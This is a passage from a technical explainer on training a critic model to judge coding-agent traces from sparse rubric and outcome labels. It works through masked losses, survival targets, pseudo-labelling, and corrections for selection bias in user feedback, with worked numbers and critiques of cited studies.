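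The delay matters much more when a developer is waiting for the agent to decide whether to try again than when o3 is labelling training data, because o3 labels each segment once and can process many in parallel. The critic has only 4 billion parameters, small enough for a team to run on its own hardware, and the version on OpenHands' model page outputs a probability for success and for each rubric label. But the critic learned those labels from o3, so it will probably mislabel the kinds of traces that o3 consistently mislabels.

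## Training one critic on full rubric labels and few outcome labels

Every segment has rubric labels from o3, but only 4,266 of the 150,290 training segments from real use have a survival label. Wang and colleagues train a single network on both kinds of label. It learns from every segment to recognise faults such as insufficient testing, and from the few with a survival label to predict how likely the work is to succeed.

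### The model and its input

The critic starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an openly available language model. A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, and its final layer uses them to predict the next word. Wang and colleagues add a different final layer, called a head, that uses the numbers to predict the probability of success and each rubric feature. OpenHands lists 26 outputs for the released model, one for success and 25 for the rubrics. There are only 24 rubric features, but user sentiment has three possible values, so it may take up two outputs. Training adjusts all 4 billion of the model's parameters as well as the head, so the labels can change how the model converts a trace into numbers.

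The critic's input is the segment's trace and the definitions of the tools the agent could use. The average segment has 38,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and one in ten has more than 69,000, but the critic reads at most 64,000 in training. If a trace is longer, the researchers cut off the oldest text. This keeps the agent's last tests and closing message, which probably reveal the most about the outcome. But it may remove the user's request, which usually comes near the start, and the critic must then judge whether the agent followed instructions the critic cannot see. The released model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, but its scores may be less reliable for traces over 64,000, because its training inputs were never longer than that.

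### A loss that skips missing labels

Each training step takes a small batch of segments, measures the critic's error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Wang and colleagues describe their loss in words, without a formula or weights. The standard form of such a masked loss is

$$L=\frac{\lambda}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i)+\frac{1}{\sum_{i,k} n_{ik}}\sum_{i,k} n_{ik}\,\ell(z_{ik},q_{ik})$$

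Here $y_i$ is 1 if segment $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $p_i$ is the critic's predicted probability of success. The mask $m_i$ is 1 if the segment has an outcome label and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum skips segments without one. Dividing by $\sum_i m_i$ averages over the outcome labels. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much success counts relative to the rubrics.

The rest of the formula treats the rubrics the same way. For feature $k$, $z_{ik}$ is o3's mark and $q_{ik}$ is the critic's prediction. The mask $n_{ik}$ is 0 if the mark is missing, as with the follow-up features of a segment that got no reply.

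The function $\ell$ is the error for a single yes-or-no label, called the cross-entropy:

$$\ell(y,p)=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

A predicted success probability of 0.7 has a cross-entropy error of 0.36 if the segment succeeded and 1.20 if it failed. User sentiment has three categories, so its error is calculated with the three-category version of cross-entropy.

Without a mask, a team would have to fill in each missing label. If it filled them in as failures, a batch with two successes, two failures and 96 unlabelled segments would teach the critic to predict a success rate of 2%, although half of the known outcomes were successes. The mask prevents this error, but the labelled segments may still be unrepresentative of the rest.

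Now suppose that 60 of these 100 segments have a reply from the user. All 100 have labels for the 15 agent and infrastructure features, and those with a reply have nine more, which makes 2,040 rubric labels. The four outcome labels might look like this:

| Segment | Outcome | Predicted success | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.22 | −0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 | 0.51 | −0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0.7 | 1.20 | +0.7 |
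| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.51 | +0.4 |

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the critic's raw score rises. The head converts this raw score into a probability. For cross-entropy, the gradient is $p-y$. Training moves each score in the direction that reduces the loss, so it lowers C's score the most.

The four losses add up to 2.45, so the success loss averaged over the four labels is 0.61, and C contributes a gradient of $0.7/4=0.175$. It is easy to mistakenly set the missing losses to zero and average over all 100 segments, which reduces the success loss to 0.024 and C's gradient to $0.7/100=0.007$. This makes every success gradient 25 times smaller but leaves the rubric gradients unchanged, so the shared network learns almost entirely from the rubrics. Making $\lambda$ 25 times larger restores the original balance.

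Common training algorithms such as Adam correct this only for the parameters that the success output alone uses. They divide each parameter's updates by the typical size of its recent gradients, but each parameter in the shared network receives one combined gradient, in which the contribution from success is still 25 times too small.

Dividing by the batch size, which is fixed, has the advantage of counting every outcome label equally even when the number of labels varies between batches, provided that the team raises the weight. If each batch instead averages over its own labels, the only label in one batch counts four times as much as each label in a batch with four.

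This probably mattered in practice. Wang and colleagues trained the final critic for 9,658 steps on 150,290 real segments and 4,238 attempts from SWE-Gym. The combined total is exactly 16 per step, which suggests a single pass through the data in batches of 16. About 64% of batches that small would contain no survival label. If they also used SWE-Gym's unit-test results as outcome labels, these made up almost half of the labels used to train the critic to predict success.

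Raising $\lambda$ further isn't always better. There are only a few thousand outcome labels, many of them noisy, so a very high weight could lead such a large network to memorise individual traces. The usual solution is to train critics with several weights and compare them on held-out labelled segments.

### Turning code survival into a target

Cross-entropy normally takes a label of 0 or 1, but code survival is a fraction. Wang and colleagues tried three ways of using that fraction. The table applies each to the first export-button segment, whose survival is 0.65, and assumes the critic currently predicts 0.65 too.

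| Rule | Target | Loss | Effect on the critic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only if every line survives | 0 | 1.05 | Lowers it |
| Success if at least half the lines survive | 1 | 0.43 | Raises it |
| Regression: predict the fraction itself | 0.65 | 0 | None |

Regression replaces cross-entropy with the squared error, $(p-y)^2$.

The date-filter segment has a survival of 0.60, so its target is 0 if every line must survive, 1 if half the lines must survive, and 0.60 if the target is the survival fraction itself. The progress bar counts as a full success under all three rules, so the half-the-lines rule doesn't separate it from the date filter. Requiring every line to survive separates it from both other segments, but that rule is fragile because a developer who renames one variable turns a success into a failure.

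Even so, the strict rule produced the best critic. Its AUC for survival in real use was 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the half-survival rule and 0.51 for regression. The AUC depends on what the test counts as success, and a test that required every line to survive would favour the strict rule. The best-of-8 results don't have this problem, because unit tests determine success. The strict critic's picks passed on 73.8% of the 148 tasks and the half-survival critic's on 72.1%, a difference of two or three tasks. The regression critic's picks passed on only 45.6%, below the 57.9% for random picks.

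The strict rule may work better because most labelled segments survived intact. Wang and colleagues found 3,673 segments with a survival of exactly 1, more than two-thirds of all survival labels. The half-survival rule counts some of the remaining segments as successes, so the critic has fewer failures to learn from.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the poor result for regression that choosing among attempts needs a well-calibrated ranking more than a close fit to the survival fraction. The poor result may instead come from smaller gradients. If the critic's output is a probability, the gradient of the squared error with respect to the logit is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$, which is never more than half the gradient of cross-entropy. For a confident mistake, such as predicting 0.9 for a segment with no surviving lines, it is 0.16 instead of 0.9. Unless the researchers raised $\lambda$ to compensate,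 the regression critic learned less from each outcome label. Cross-entropy with a target of 0.65 would keep the partial credit without shrinking the gradient, but the researchers don't report a critic trained that way.

### Why learning the rubrics can help

The head calculates every output from the same internal numbers. If $h$ is that list of numbers, the predicted probability of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

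Only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are specific to the success output. All the labels train the rest of the network, which produces $h$.

A critic trained only on outcomes has to learn both which patterns to look for and how much each one matters from about 4,000 very long traces. If training on rubric labels has already taught the critic to detect untested code, the outcome labels only need to set the weight for that signal. The rubrics may also make the critic less likely to rely on coincidental patterns. For example, if one language model happened to produce most of the successful segments, the critic could learn to recognise that model's style. Wang and colleagues suspect that critics trained only on outcomes rely on such cues, and adding the rubrics raised their best-of-8 result by 10.2 percentage points.

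The critic learns to reproduce many of o3's labels. Its AUC averaged 0.78 across the 15 agent and infrastructure features, with 0.94 for looping, 0.70 for ignored instructions, and lower scores for a few others. Looping is visible in the trace, while spotting an ignored instruction requires comparing the work with the request.

To predict the follow-up features, the critic has to forecast how the user will react, because the trace ends when the agent finishes. A complaint about the date filter can therefore teach the critic something about the first attempt even if nobody ever merges the code. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate these forecasts are.

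Rubric training helps less when the features are only weakly related to the outcome, as most of them seem to be in real use. A network could also predict all 24 features without learning to check whether exported rows respect a date filter. It might lose details that matter for success, because a batch like the one above trains the same parameters on 2,040 rubric labels and only four outcome labels.

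Consistent annotation errors are another problem because, unlike random mistakes, they don't largely cancel out over 150,000 segments. Suppose o3 marks insufficient testing whenever the agent writes no test file, even if the agent opened the page and tried the button. The network then learns to detect missing test files. The outcome labels come from developers' actions, so training on them can reduce the weight the network gives to missing test files, but there may be too few labels to teach it what a manual check looks like.

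Adding more rubric labels seems to stop helping fairly early. The critic's picks passed on 78.0% of all SWE-bench tasks after 2,000 steps, about a fifth of the training, and on 77.8% at the end. Random picks passed on 73.2%. Later training may still have improved the critic's predictions for real use, which this comparison doesn't cover.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

A team can have a model predict a missing outcome instead of skipping it, and train on the prediction, which is called a pseudo-label. In self-training, a model labels the examples it is most confident about, trains on them and repeats the process.

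A critic trained on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. If it wrongly gives high scores to segments with long closing summaries, it will label those segments as successes, and training on them will strengthen the error. The rubric labels from o3 can also be wrong, but they don't depend on the critic's current scores.

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to fill in rewards when only 20% of the training problems had known answers. Small language models learned by reinforcement learning to solve the problems, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and short programs.

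Their own method builds a graph from earlier attempts. It connects each problem to the seven most similar problems and to the model's attempts at it, with each attempt split into reasoning and a final answer. A neural network passes information along these connections and learns from the labelled attempts to predict whether a new attempt is correct. The researchers then freeze this predictor so that it doesn't change along with the model it rewards. In the self-training version, the model instead supplies rewards for the 30% of unlabelled attempts in which it is most confident.

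The table shows average test scores for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. A dash means Luo and colleagues did not report that combination.

| Reward for problems without answers | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (skip the problems) | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Self-training | – | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| Graph predictor | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| Graph predictor, each reward flipped with 50% probability | 67.1 | – |
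| Correct reward | 70.5 | 79.1 |

Self-training did worse than skipping the unlabelled problems. For the smaller model, the graph predictor closed 69% of the gap between skipping those problems and having every answer. It closed 39% of the gap for the larger model. Luo and colleagues describe the larger model's result as 97.3% of its performance with full labels, but skipping the unlabelled problems already reached 95.6%.

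The test with flipped rewards casts doubt on how much the predictions contributed. Flipping a reward with a probability of 50% makes it random, but training with these random rewards still beat skipping the problems by 4.4 points. About four-fifths of the smaller model's gain therefore didn't require accurate predictions. Some of the gain may come from practising on more varied problems. In the same number of steps, the run with labels alone would have repeated its 1,108 problems about 47 times, compared with about nine times for the full set of 5,546. Luo and colleagues cite the small drop in the score after flipping as evidence that the method tolerates random errors. They didn't test consistent errors, which are more dangerous because they reward the same mistake every time.

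The results are weaker for the tasks closest to a coding agent's work. The predictor's AUC was about 0.94 for mathematics, but 0.72 and 0.83 for the two sets of programming problems. The larger model solved one fewer problem on each programming test than with labels alone. In a separate experiment on human preferences between chatbot responses, predicted rewards raised the model's agreement with people from 57.3% to 59.0%, while full labels raised it to 63.0%.

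Another approach is to use human labels to decide where to draw the line between good and bad. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, started with 611 pairs of chat responses, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and 20,786 single responses without ratings. They scored each response by the average log-probability per token that the model in training assigned to it. They then used the pairs to find the threshold $\delta$ with the smallest estimated risk of error:

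$$R(\delta)=P(\text{preferred})\,P(r<\delta\mid\text{preferred})+P(\text{rejected})\,P(r>\delta\mid\text{rejected})$$

Here $r$ is a response's score. Unrated responses scoring above $\delta$ count as preferred and the others as rejected. At the start, the human pairs have all the weight in the loss. Their weight then declines towards their share of the data, about 3%.

The language model Mistral, trained this way, won 26.7% of comparisons on a chat benchmark after an adjustment for response length. The best alternative method won 18.2% with the same pairs and 19.1% with ten times as many. Without the length adjustment, however, Mistral won 18.1%, slightly less than the 18.7% for the alternative with ten times as many pairs. Llama 3 trained this way did no better than with the best alternative when both methods had 611 pairs. The unrated responses came from examples collected for models to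 imitate, so most were probably good. Real agent traces include many failures, and a wrong pseudo-label would do more harm there.

A simpler experiment in the same work suggests that the model's existing tendencies can matter more than the human labels. Lee and colleagues trained a small model to prefer the shortest word in a list to the longest, but swapped the labels in half of the pairs. Such labels contain no information about which word is better, yet accuracy was 75.7% with ten pairs. The model may have already favored short words, with the pseudo-labels reinforcing this correct tendency. With 100 pairs, accuracy fell to 56.3%.

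In mathematics, several attempts at a problem can reach the same answer, so a model can create pseudo-labels by majority vote. *TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats the most common answer as correct when the true one is missing. If five of eight attempts reach 42 and the other three reach the correct answer, 40, voting rewards 42 and makes it more common in later attempts. When the researchers trained one model without any true answers, its performance collapsed within tens of steps.

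The method filters out unreliable votes by tracking the model's progress on each problem. On every pass through the data, it records the share of the model's attempts that match the known answer or, if there is none, the vote. These shares form a curve, which rises if they are, for example, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 over three passes. Training starts with labelled problems only, then adds the unlabelled problems whose curves are most similar to the average curve for reliable problems. Similarity is measured by cosine similarity, which compares the shapes of the curves and ignores their overall height. A wrong answer that steadily gains votes could therefore still pass the filter.

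The filter made a large difference. With 1,000 labelled problems, the average score on mathematics tests was 39.4%. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems gave 39.2% with voting alone and 42.6% with the filter. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the score was 45.6%, compared with 43.1% for the 4,000 labelled problems alone and 45.5% for a model trained on 45,000 labels. The fully labelled model scored higher on two of the mathematics tests and tied on another, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as better than full labelling on every benchmark.

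This method is hard to apply to a coding agent. Two attempts at the export button will rarely contain identical code, so there is no simple way to count votes. The learning curves also require repeated attempts at the same task, while a real user normally makes a request once.

*DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) combines voting with rewards that resemble rubric features. Its model checks a factual claim by asking and answering questions about a document. Four of its seven rewards measure qualities such as whether the questions are answerable and distinct, so they don't require the correct verdict on the claim. For a claim without a label, the method drops the reward for a correct verdict, which is similar to masking, and replaces another reward with one based on agreement among the model's attempts.

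The model's accuracy was 83.7% before training, 84.6% after training with labels for 10% of the claims, and 86.3% after training with full labels. Training with few labels therefore achieved about a third of the improvement that full labels did. Even that result depended on more than 10% of the labels, because the researchers had used the full set to select most of the training claims by difficulty and to balance true and false ones.

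These experiments give a coding team little reason to start with pseudo-labels. Most of the experiments had exact answers for the labelled problems, whereas merges and code survival are noisy labels even when they are available. Masking missing outcomes is the safer starting point, and a team should fill them in only if doing so produces a better critic than masking does.

### Choosing which segments to label

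A team can't choose which developers respond, but it can choose which segments to send to a paid engineer, who might judge a few hundred. If it selects them only by how uncertain the critic is, it can waste labels on situations that have little effect on the trained system, as Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026) found in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*.

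They worked with simulated navigation and running tasks, using large records of movements without rewards. Their method repeatedly picks a movement to label, updates a reward model, trains a new policy (the rule for choosing actions) and uses it to make the next pick. The score for each candidate is

$$\text{score}=\rho\,\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the reward model's uncertainty and $\rho$ measures how readily that situation leads to others that currently look valuable. A candidate with $\sigma=1$ and $\rho=0.01$ scores 0.005. One with half the uncertainty but $\rho=0.05$ scores 0.01, so the method labels it first. The reasoning is that errors in the reward model matter most in situations that a good policy would reach.

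In a large maze, this method needed labels for 0.15% of the recorded states to reach 95% of the performance with full labels. Choosing states by uncertainty alone required 2.79%, and choosing them at random required 2.88%. In the running task, the figures were 0.71%, 2.49% and 7.06%, in the same order.

For a coding critic, a team could estimate uncertainty from disagreement between several trained critics and prioritize traces like those the agent is likely to produce after further training. Zhang and colleagues did not test language models, and their simulations returned the true reward for every query. An engineer's judgement is less reliable, especially when the critics are uncertain about a segment because the request was ambiguous. The team would also need a separate random sample to test the critic, because segments chosen this way have a different success rate from ordinary work.

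## Correcting for feedback that is missing for a reason

Masking skips every missing outcome, regardless of why it is missing. But if dissatisfied users respond more often than satisfied ones, the remaining labels make the agent look worse than it is. A team can correct for this if it knows how likely each kind of user is to respond, but it can rarely learn that from the feedback alone.

### Three kinds of missing label

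Propensity is the probability that a given piece of work receives feedback at all. Statisticians distinguish three cases by what the propensity depends on.

| Case | Propensity depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the work | The product picks 5% of sessions by lottery, and all of those users answer |
| Missing at random | Only things the team has recorded | Users rate long sessions more often, whether or not the code works |
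| Missing not at random | Quality itself, even among sessions whose records look alike | Users who hit a bug leave a rating and the others don't |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the labels are random only among sessions with the same records.

Let $x$ be the trace, let $Y$ be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and let $R$ be 1 if the work has a label. Masked training teaches the critic to predict $P(Y=1\mid x,R=1)$, the success rate among labelled work that looks like $x$. If labels are missing completely at random, or at random given the trace, this equals $P(Y=1\mid x)$ and masking doesn't bias the critic. The critic still needs some labels for every kind of work, and its input must include whatever affects the labelling propensity. Suppose paying customers rate more often and the agent fails more often on their projects. If the trace doesn't show who pays, masking gives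 a biased critic, although the team could use its billing records to correct the bias.

When labels are missing not at random, let $e_1(x)$ be the propensity for successful work and $e_0(x)$ the propensity for failed work. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the critic learns:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,R=1)}{P(Y=0\mid x,R=1)}=\frac{e_1(x)}{e_0(x)}\cdot\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}$$

If $e_1/e_0$ is the same for every trace, the scores are all wrong but stay in the right order, which hurts calibration but not AUC or best-of-K. If the ratio varies, the order can change too. Suppose the agent succeeds on 80% of web pages and 60% of data scripts. If dissatisfied web users are ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, while script users are equally likely to respond whether or not they are satisfied, the critic learns a success rate of 29% for web pages and 60% for scripts, and wrongly ranks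 scripts higher. The ratio probably varies less among attempts at a single task than between tasks, because those attempts share a user and a project.

Labelled data can't show which case applies. Chen and colleagues found that rated and unrated sessions were similar on the features they measured, but the two groups could still differ in how often the code works. They also used a model's predictions for unrated sessions to make their estimates of average satisfaction more precise, correcting for the model's errors on rated sessions. That correction is valid only if both groups come from the same distribution.

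### Why code survival is missing

Segments whose commits can't be traced into a merged change lack a survival label for different reasons. When a developer commits the agent's edits by hand, the label is missing mostly because of habit, and a team that records who the developer is can treat it as missing at random. When the agent only answered a question, it wrote no lines that could survive, so no label is missing. But when a developer discards the edits, the label is missing because the work was bad.

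Discarded work can badly skew the labels. Suppose the agent writes 100 segments of code, 60 good and 40 bad, and developers discard 30 of the bad ones before committing. The labelled segments are then 60 good and 10 bad, so the success rate appears to be 86% instead of 60%. The critic learns to distinguish code that developers kept from code that they committed and later changed. It gets almost no examples of code that they rejected on sight, except from benchmark attempts, where the tests label every failure.

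The survival labels barely constrain the true success rate. Wang and colleagues collected 151,837 segments, of which 3,673 have a label showing that every line survived. The success rate would be 2% if all the unlabelled segments had failed and 99% if they had all succeeded. The test set contains only labelled segments, so the critic's AUC for survival applies only to work that reached a commit.

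### Weighting by inverse propensity

Star ratings and thumbs can overrepresent failures, which is the opposite of the bias in code survival. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 sessions, 800 good and 200 bad. Users rate 1% of the good sessions and 10% of the bad ones, and every rating is correct. The team receives 8 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so only 29% of the ratings are positive.

Inverse propensity weighting counts each label as $1/e_i$ labels, where $e_i$ is its propensity:

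$$\hat{Q}=\frac{\sum_i R_i Y_i/e_i}{\sum_i R_i/e_i}$$

Each positive rating stands for 100 good sessions and each negative rating for 10 bad ones. The estimated share of good sessions is therefore $800/(800+200)$, or 80%, which is correct. The same weights can multiply the error on each labelled segment in a critic's training loss.

The calculation works only because the propensities are known. The estimate falls to 67% if the team assumes that users rate 2% of good sessions, and rises to 98% if it assumes 0.1%. *PUe* (2026), which applies such weights to biased labels, warns that a wrong propensity close to zero can cause a large bias. Large weights also amplify random variation. With 5 positive ratings instead of 8, the estimate would be 71% even with the right propensities.

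Doubly robust methods add a model that predicts the missing outcomes. They average its predictions over all the work, then use the weighted labels to correct their average error. The result is right if either the propensities or the predictions are right. When quality affects who responds, both can easily be wrong, since the prediction model learns from the same biased labels.

### When silence is the only alternative to praise

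Many products record only a positive signal, such as a user copying an answer. A coding team that trusts its merges but not its rejections has similar data. Learning from known positives and unlabelled examples is called positive-unlabelled learning. The survey *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) gives two possible reasons for a missing label: the example is negative, or it is positive and nobody labelled it.

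*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicitRM, which trains a reward model for chat responses from implicit feedback such as copying. It assumes that users copy a response only if they are satisfied and also act on that satisfaction. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy from a casual conversation, even one they enjoy, so not copying is stronger evidence of dissatisfaction after a factual question.

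Every response belongs to one of four groups, but we can tell which one only if the user copies the response. The last column shows the probability that an uncopied response belongs to each group, assuming the model currently estimates that 60% of users are satisfied and 5% act.

| Group | Satisfied | Acts | Copy | Probability without a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
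| Positive and passive | yes | no | no | 0.59 |
| Negative and active | no | yes | no | 0.02 |
| Negative and passive | no | no | no | 0.39 |

The "negative and active" users would have copied a good answer but decline to copy a bad one.

Two small neural networks supply the estimates. One predicts satisfaction and the other predicts action, and both read the output of the same frozen language model. Each training step has three parts:

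1. The networks estimate satisfaction and action for each response in the batch.
2. The method calculates the four group probabilities from these estimates and holds them fixed.
3. It updates both networks towards the group probabilities.

For an uncopied response, the satisfaction network's target is 0.59, the probability that the user was satisfied, and the action network's target is 0.02. If silence counted as failure, the satisfaction network's target would be 0. For a copied response, both targets are 1. The next step repeats the process with the updated estimates.

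Wang, Yang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets in which every response had a rating. They split the ratings into good and bad, simulated which good responses users would copy, and hid the other labels during training. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
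| Silence counts as negative | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Positive-unlabelled (nnPU) | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Positive-unlabelled (LaGAM) | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM also had a higher $R^2$ than the other methods the researchers tried, though some of those had a smaller mean absolute error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback. Inverse propensity weighting and the doubly robust method did poorly partly because the researchers had to adapt them by counting silence as negative feedback.

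The simulation leaves out the problem that motivates the method. A simulated user's chance of acting depends only on whether the response is good, regardless of its topic or wording. All good responses are therefore equally likely to be copied, as standard positive-unlabelled methods assume. The simulated data doesn't include anything like the difference between factual questions and casual conversation.

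When the propensity is constant, the copy rate is proportional to the satisfaction rate. A model that counts silence as failure should then rank responses correctly, given enough data, but score them all too low. $R^2$ penalizes scores that are too low, so part of ImplicitRM's lead may come from better calibration rather than better ranking. Reinforcement learning, where training compared four responses to each prompt, provides some evidence of better ranking. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ImplicitRM's rewards scored 92.6% on HarmBench, a safety test, compared with 83.8% when silence was treated as negative and 90.6% with LaGAM.

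In another test, freezing the action network lowered $R^2$ on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.79 to 0.65. Wang, Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that propensities differ between responses, but their simulation gave every good response the same propensity. The drop more likely occurred because the frozen network was stuck at the wrong value.

### The data fix only a product

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that their training loss is unbiased, meaning it equals, on average, the loss they would compute if they knew every user's true satisfaction. The proof assumes the group probabilities are correct. The method calculates those probabilities from its own two estimates, so the loss is guaranteed to be unbiased only if those estimates are correct.

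Suppose users copy 3% of some kind of response. Here are two explanations:

| | Users satisfied | Satisfied users who copy | Copy rate | Satisfied among those who don't copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular but rarely copied | 60% | 5% | 3% | 59% |
| Unpopular but often copied | 5% | 60% | 3% | 2% |

ImplicitRM cannot distinguish between them. If its networks currently hold the "popular" estimates, the satisfaction target is 1 for the 3% of responses with a copy and 0.588 for the rest. The average target is $0.03+0.97\times0.588=0.60$, which equals the current estimate, so training does not change it. With the "unpopular" estimates, the average target is $0.03+0.97\times0.021=0.05$, and training does not change those estimates either. Any pair of estimates whose product is 3% is equally stable.

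The training objective doesn't determine which network measures satisfaction, because swapping the two leaves the total loss unchanged. If both start with the same estimate for this kind of response, they receive the same targets, stay equal and end at about 17% each, since $0.17\times0.17\approx0.03$. In practice, the result depends partly on the starting values, the shape of the networks and when training stops.

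Statisticians had described this problem before anyone applied it to reward models. Write $s(x)$ for the observed rate of positive labels, $y(x)$ for the true success rate and $e(x)$ for the propensity among successes. Then

$$s(x)=e(x)\,y(x)$$

Only $s(x)$ is observable. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) calls separating the other two "clearly impossible in general". *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the extreme case of a model that fits the data perfectly by setting every propensity to 1 and predicting that all silent users are dissatisfied.

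Separating satisfaction from propensity requires information beyond the feedback itself. The simplest assumption is that the propensity is a constant $c$, so that $y(x)=s(x)/c$. If satisfied users copy 5% of the time on every topic, a copy rate of 3% means that 60% of users are satisfied. The team still has to find $c$, and the assumption fails if satisfied users copy more often on some topics than on others.

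Another option is to restrict the shape of the two functions. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that each is a logistic function of the features, an S-shaped curve with its own weights. They prove that the observed rates then determine both curves, but not which curve is which, so the 60% and 5% in the example could still be swapped. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk resolve this in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (2023) by assuming that success depends more strongly on the features than the propensity does. That assumption is hard to justify for feedback on an agent, because whether a user responds may depend strongly on the length of the session, while success depends on a detail such as the date filter. The proof also doesn't apply to a large neural network, which can produce far more shapes than a logistic curve.

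Bekker and Davis make an assumption that a product team can examine more easily. They suppose that the propensity depends only on a known part of the input, such as the topic, and that some examples within each topic are certain to be positive. If the task is to identify commercial web pages, for instance, any page with a "buy" button is certain to be positive. The share of these certain positives that are labeled gives the propensity for the topic. For a coding agent, the known part might be the type of project, and the certain positives might be segments whose result an engineer has confirmed.

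Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, avoid assumptions about the propensity's form by collecting a confidence score for each labelled positive. The score is the probability that an example with those features is positive, and could be obtained by averaging several annotators' judgements. Dividing the observed label rate by the confidence gives the propensity, so a 3% copy rate and a confidence of 60% imply a propensity of 5%. Kumagai et al. prove that the scores can be systematically too high or too low and still lead to the best possible ranking, provided that their order is right. For agent traces, finding that order is much of what a critic is supposed to do.

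### When users can also complain

A thumbs-down button gives the team more information, but not enough. In the example with 1,000 sessions, the team sees 8 positive and 20 negative ratings. All of these explanations fit:

| Sessions that are good | Good sessions rated | Bad sessions rated |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 4% |
| 80% | 1% | 10% |

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to estimate the average quality of a deployed language model from counts of user feedback. They described the problem as two equations in three unknowns, and tested whether prior assumptions about how users respond could supply the missing information.

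They took 20,000 responses from UltraFeedback, counted a GPT-4 score of 7 or more out of 10 as good, and grouped the prompts by topic. About half of the responses fitted no topic, so they dropped those and kept 10,232 across 18 topics. They then simulated user ratings. In each topic, satisfied users rated responses between 2% and 12% of the time, and dissatisfied users were more likely to do so by a factor that varied between topics. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true quality, in percentage points, for different upper limits on that factor.

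| Method | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of positive ratings | 2.5 | 18 | 36 | 43 |
| Inverse propensity by topic | 0.2 | 12 | 25 | 31 |
| Weak priors, separate rates for each topic | 11 | 24 | 33 | 36 |
| Priors about how users respond | 12.5 | 4 | 8 | 13 |

Weighting by topic is nearly perfect when only the topic affects who responds, but it fails when quality also affects who responds. With a limit of 10, the four models without informative priors were off by 22 to 33 points. The informed model assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to, with some room for error in both. It was off by 4 to 13 points throughout. The abstract gives the raw share's error as 25 to 43 points, but in the detailed results it is as low as 2.5. That was when dissatisfied users were no more likely to respond than satisfied ones,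 and the informed model then did worse than no correction.

The test favoured the informed model, because its assumed response rate of 7% is also the average base rate in the simulator. For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the share of sessions with each kind of rating, assuming that half of all sessions are good. In the 1,000-session example, 0.8% of sessions have a thumbs-up and 2% a thumbs-down. This method gives a response rate of 1.6% for satisfied users and a ratio of 2.5, which is the 50% row of the table above. It centres the estimate on 50% whatever the counts are, because it assumes 50% at the start. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that wide priors absorb the error, but wide priors also make the estimate imprecise. Across 50 repeated simulations, the model's 95% intervals always contained the true value, but their median width was 40 points.

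The direction of the bias is also uncertain. The informed model is weighted towards dissatisfied users responding more, but the average rating in the OpenHands study was 4.07 out of 5. If satisfied users were more likely to rate in that study, the correction would move the estimate in the wrong direction.

Checking predictions against new feedback doesn't show which explanation is right either. A simpler model that ignored how quality affects whether people respond predicted held-out feedback almost as well as the informed model, but its estimate of true quality was off by 26 points, compared with 8 for the informed model. Both explanations predict the same ratings, so more ratings of the same kind can't distinguish them.

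### Getting the missing information

The most reliable solution is to label a random sample of sessions, whether or not the user responded. If an engineer judges 100 of the 1,000 sessions and finds 80 good, the estimated share of good sessions is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. This estimate is already more useful than the 28 volunteered ratings, and it also supplies the missing equation. If 80% of all sessions are good, the 8 positive ratings come from about 800 good sessions and the 20 negative ones from about 200 bad sessions, so the propensities to respond are about 1% for good sessions and 10% for bad ones.

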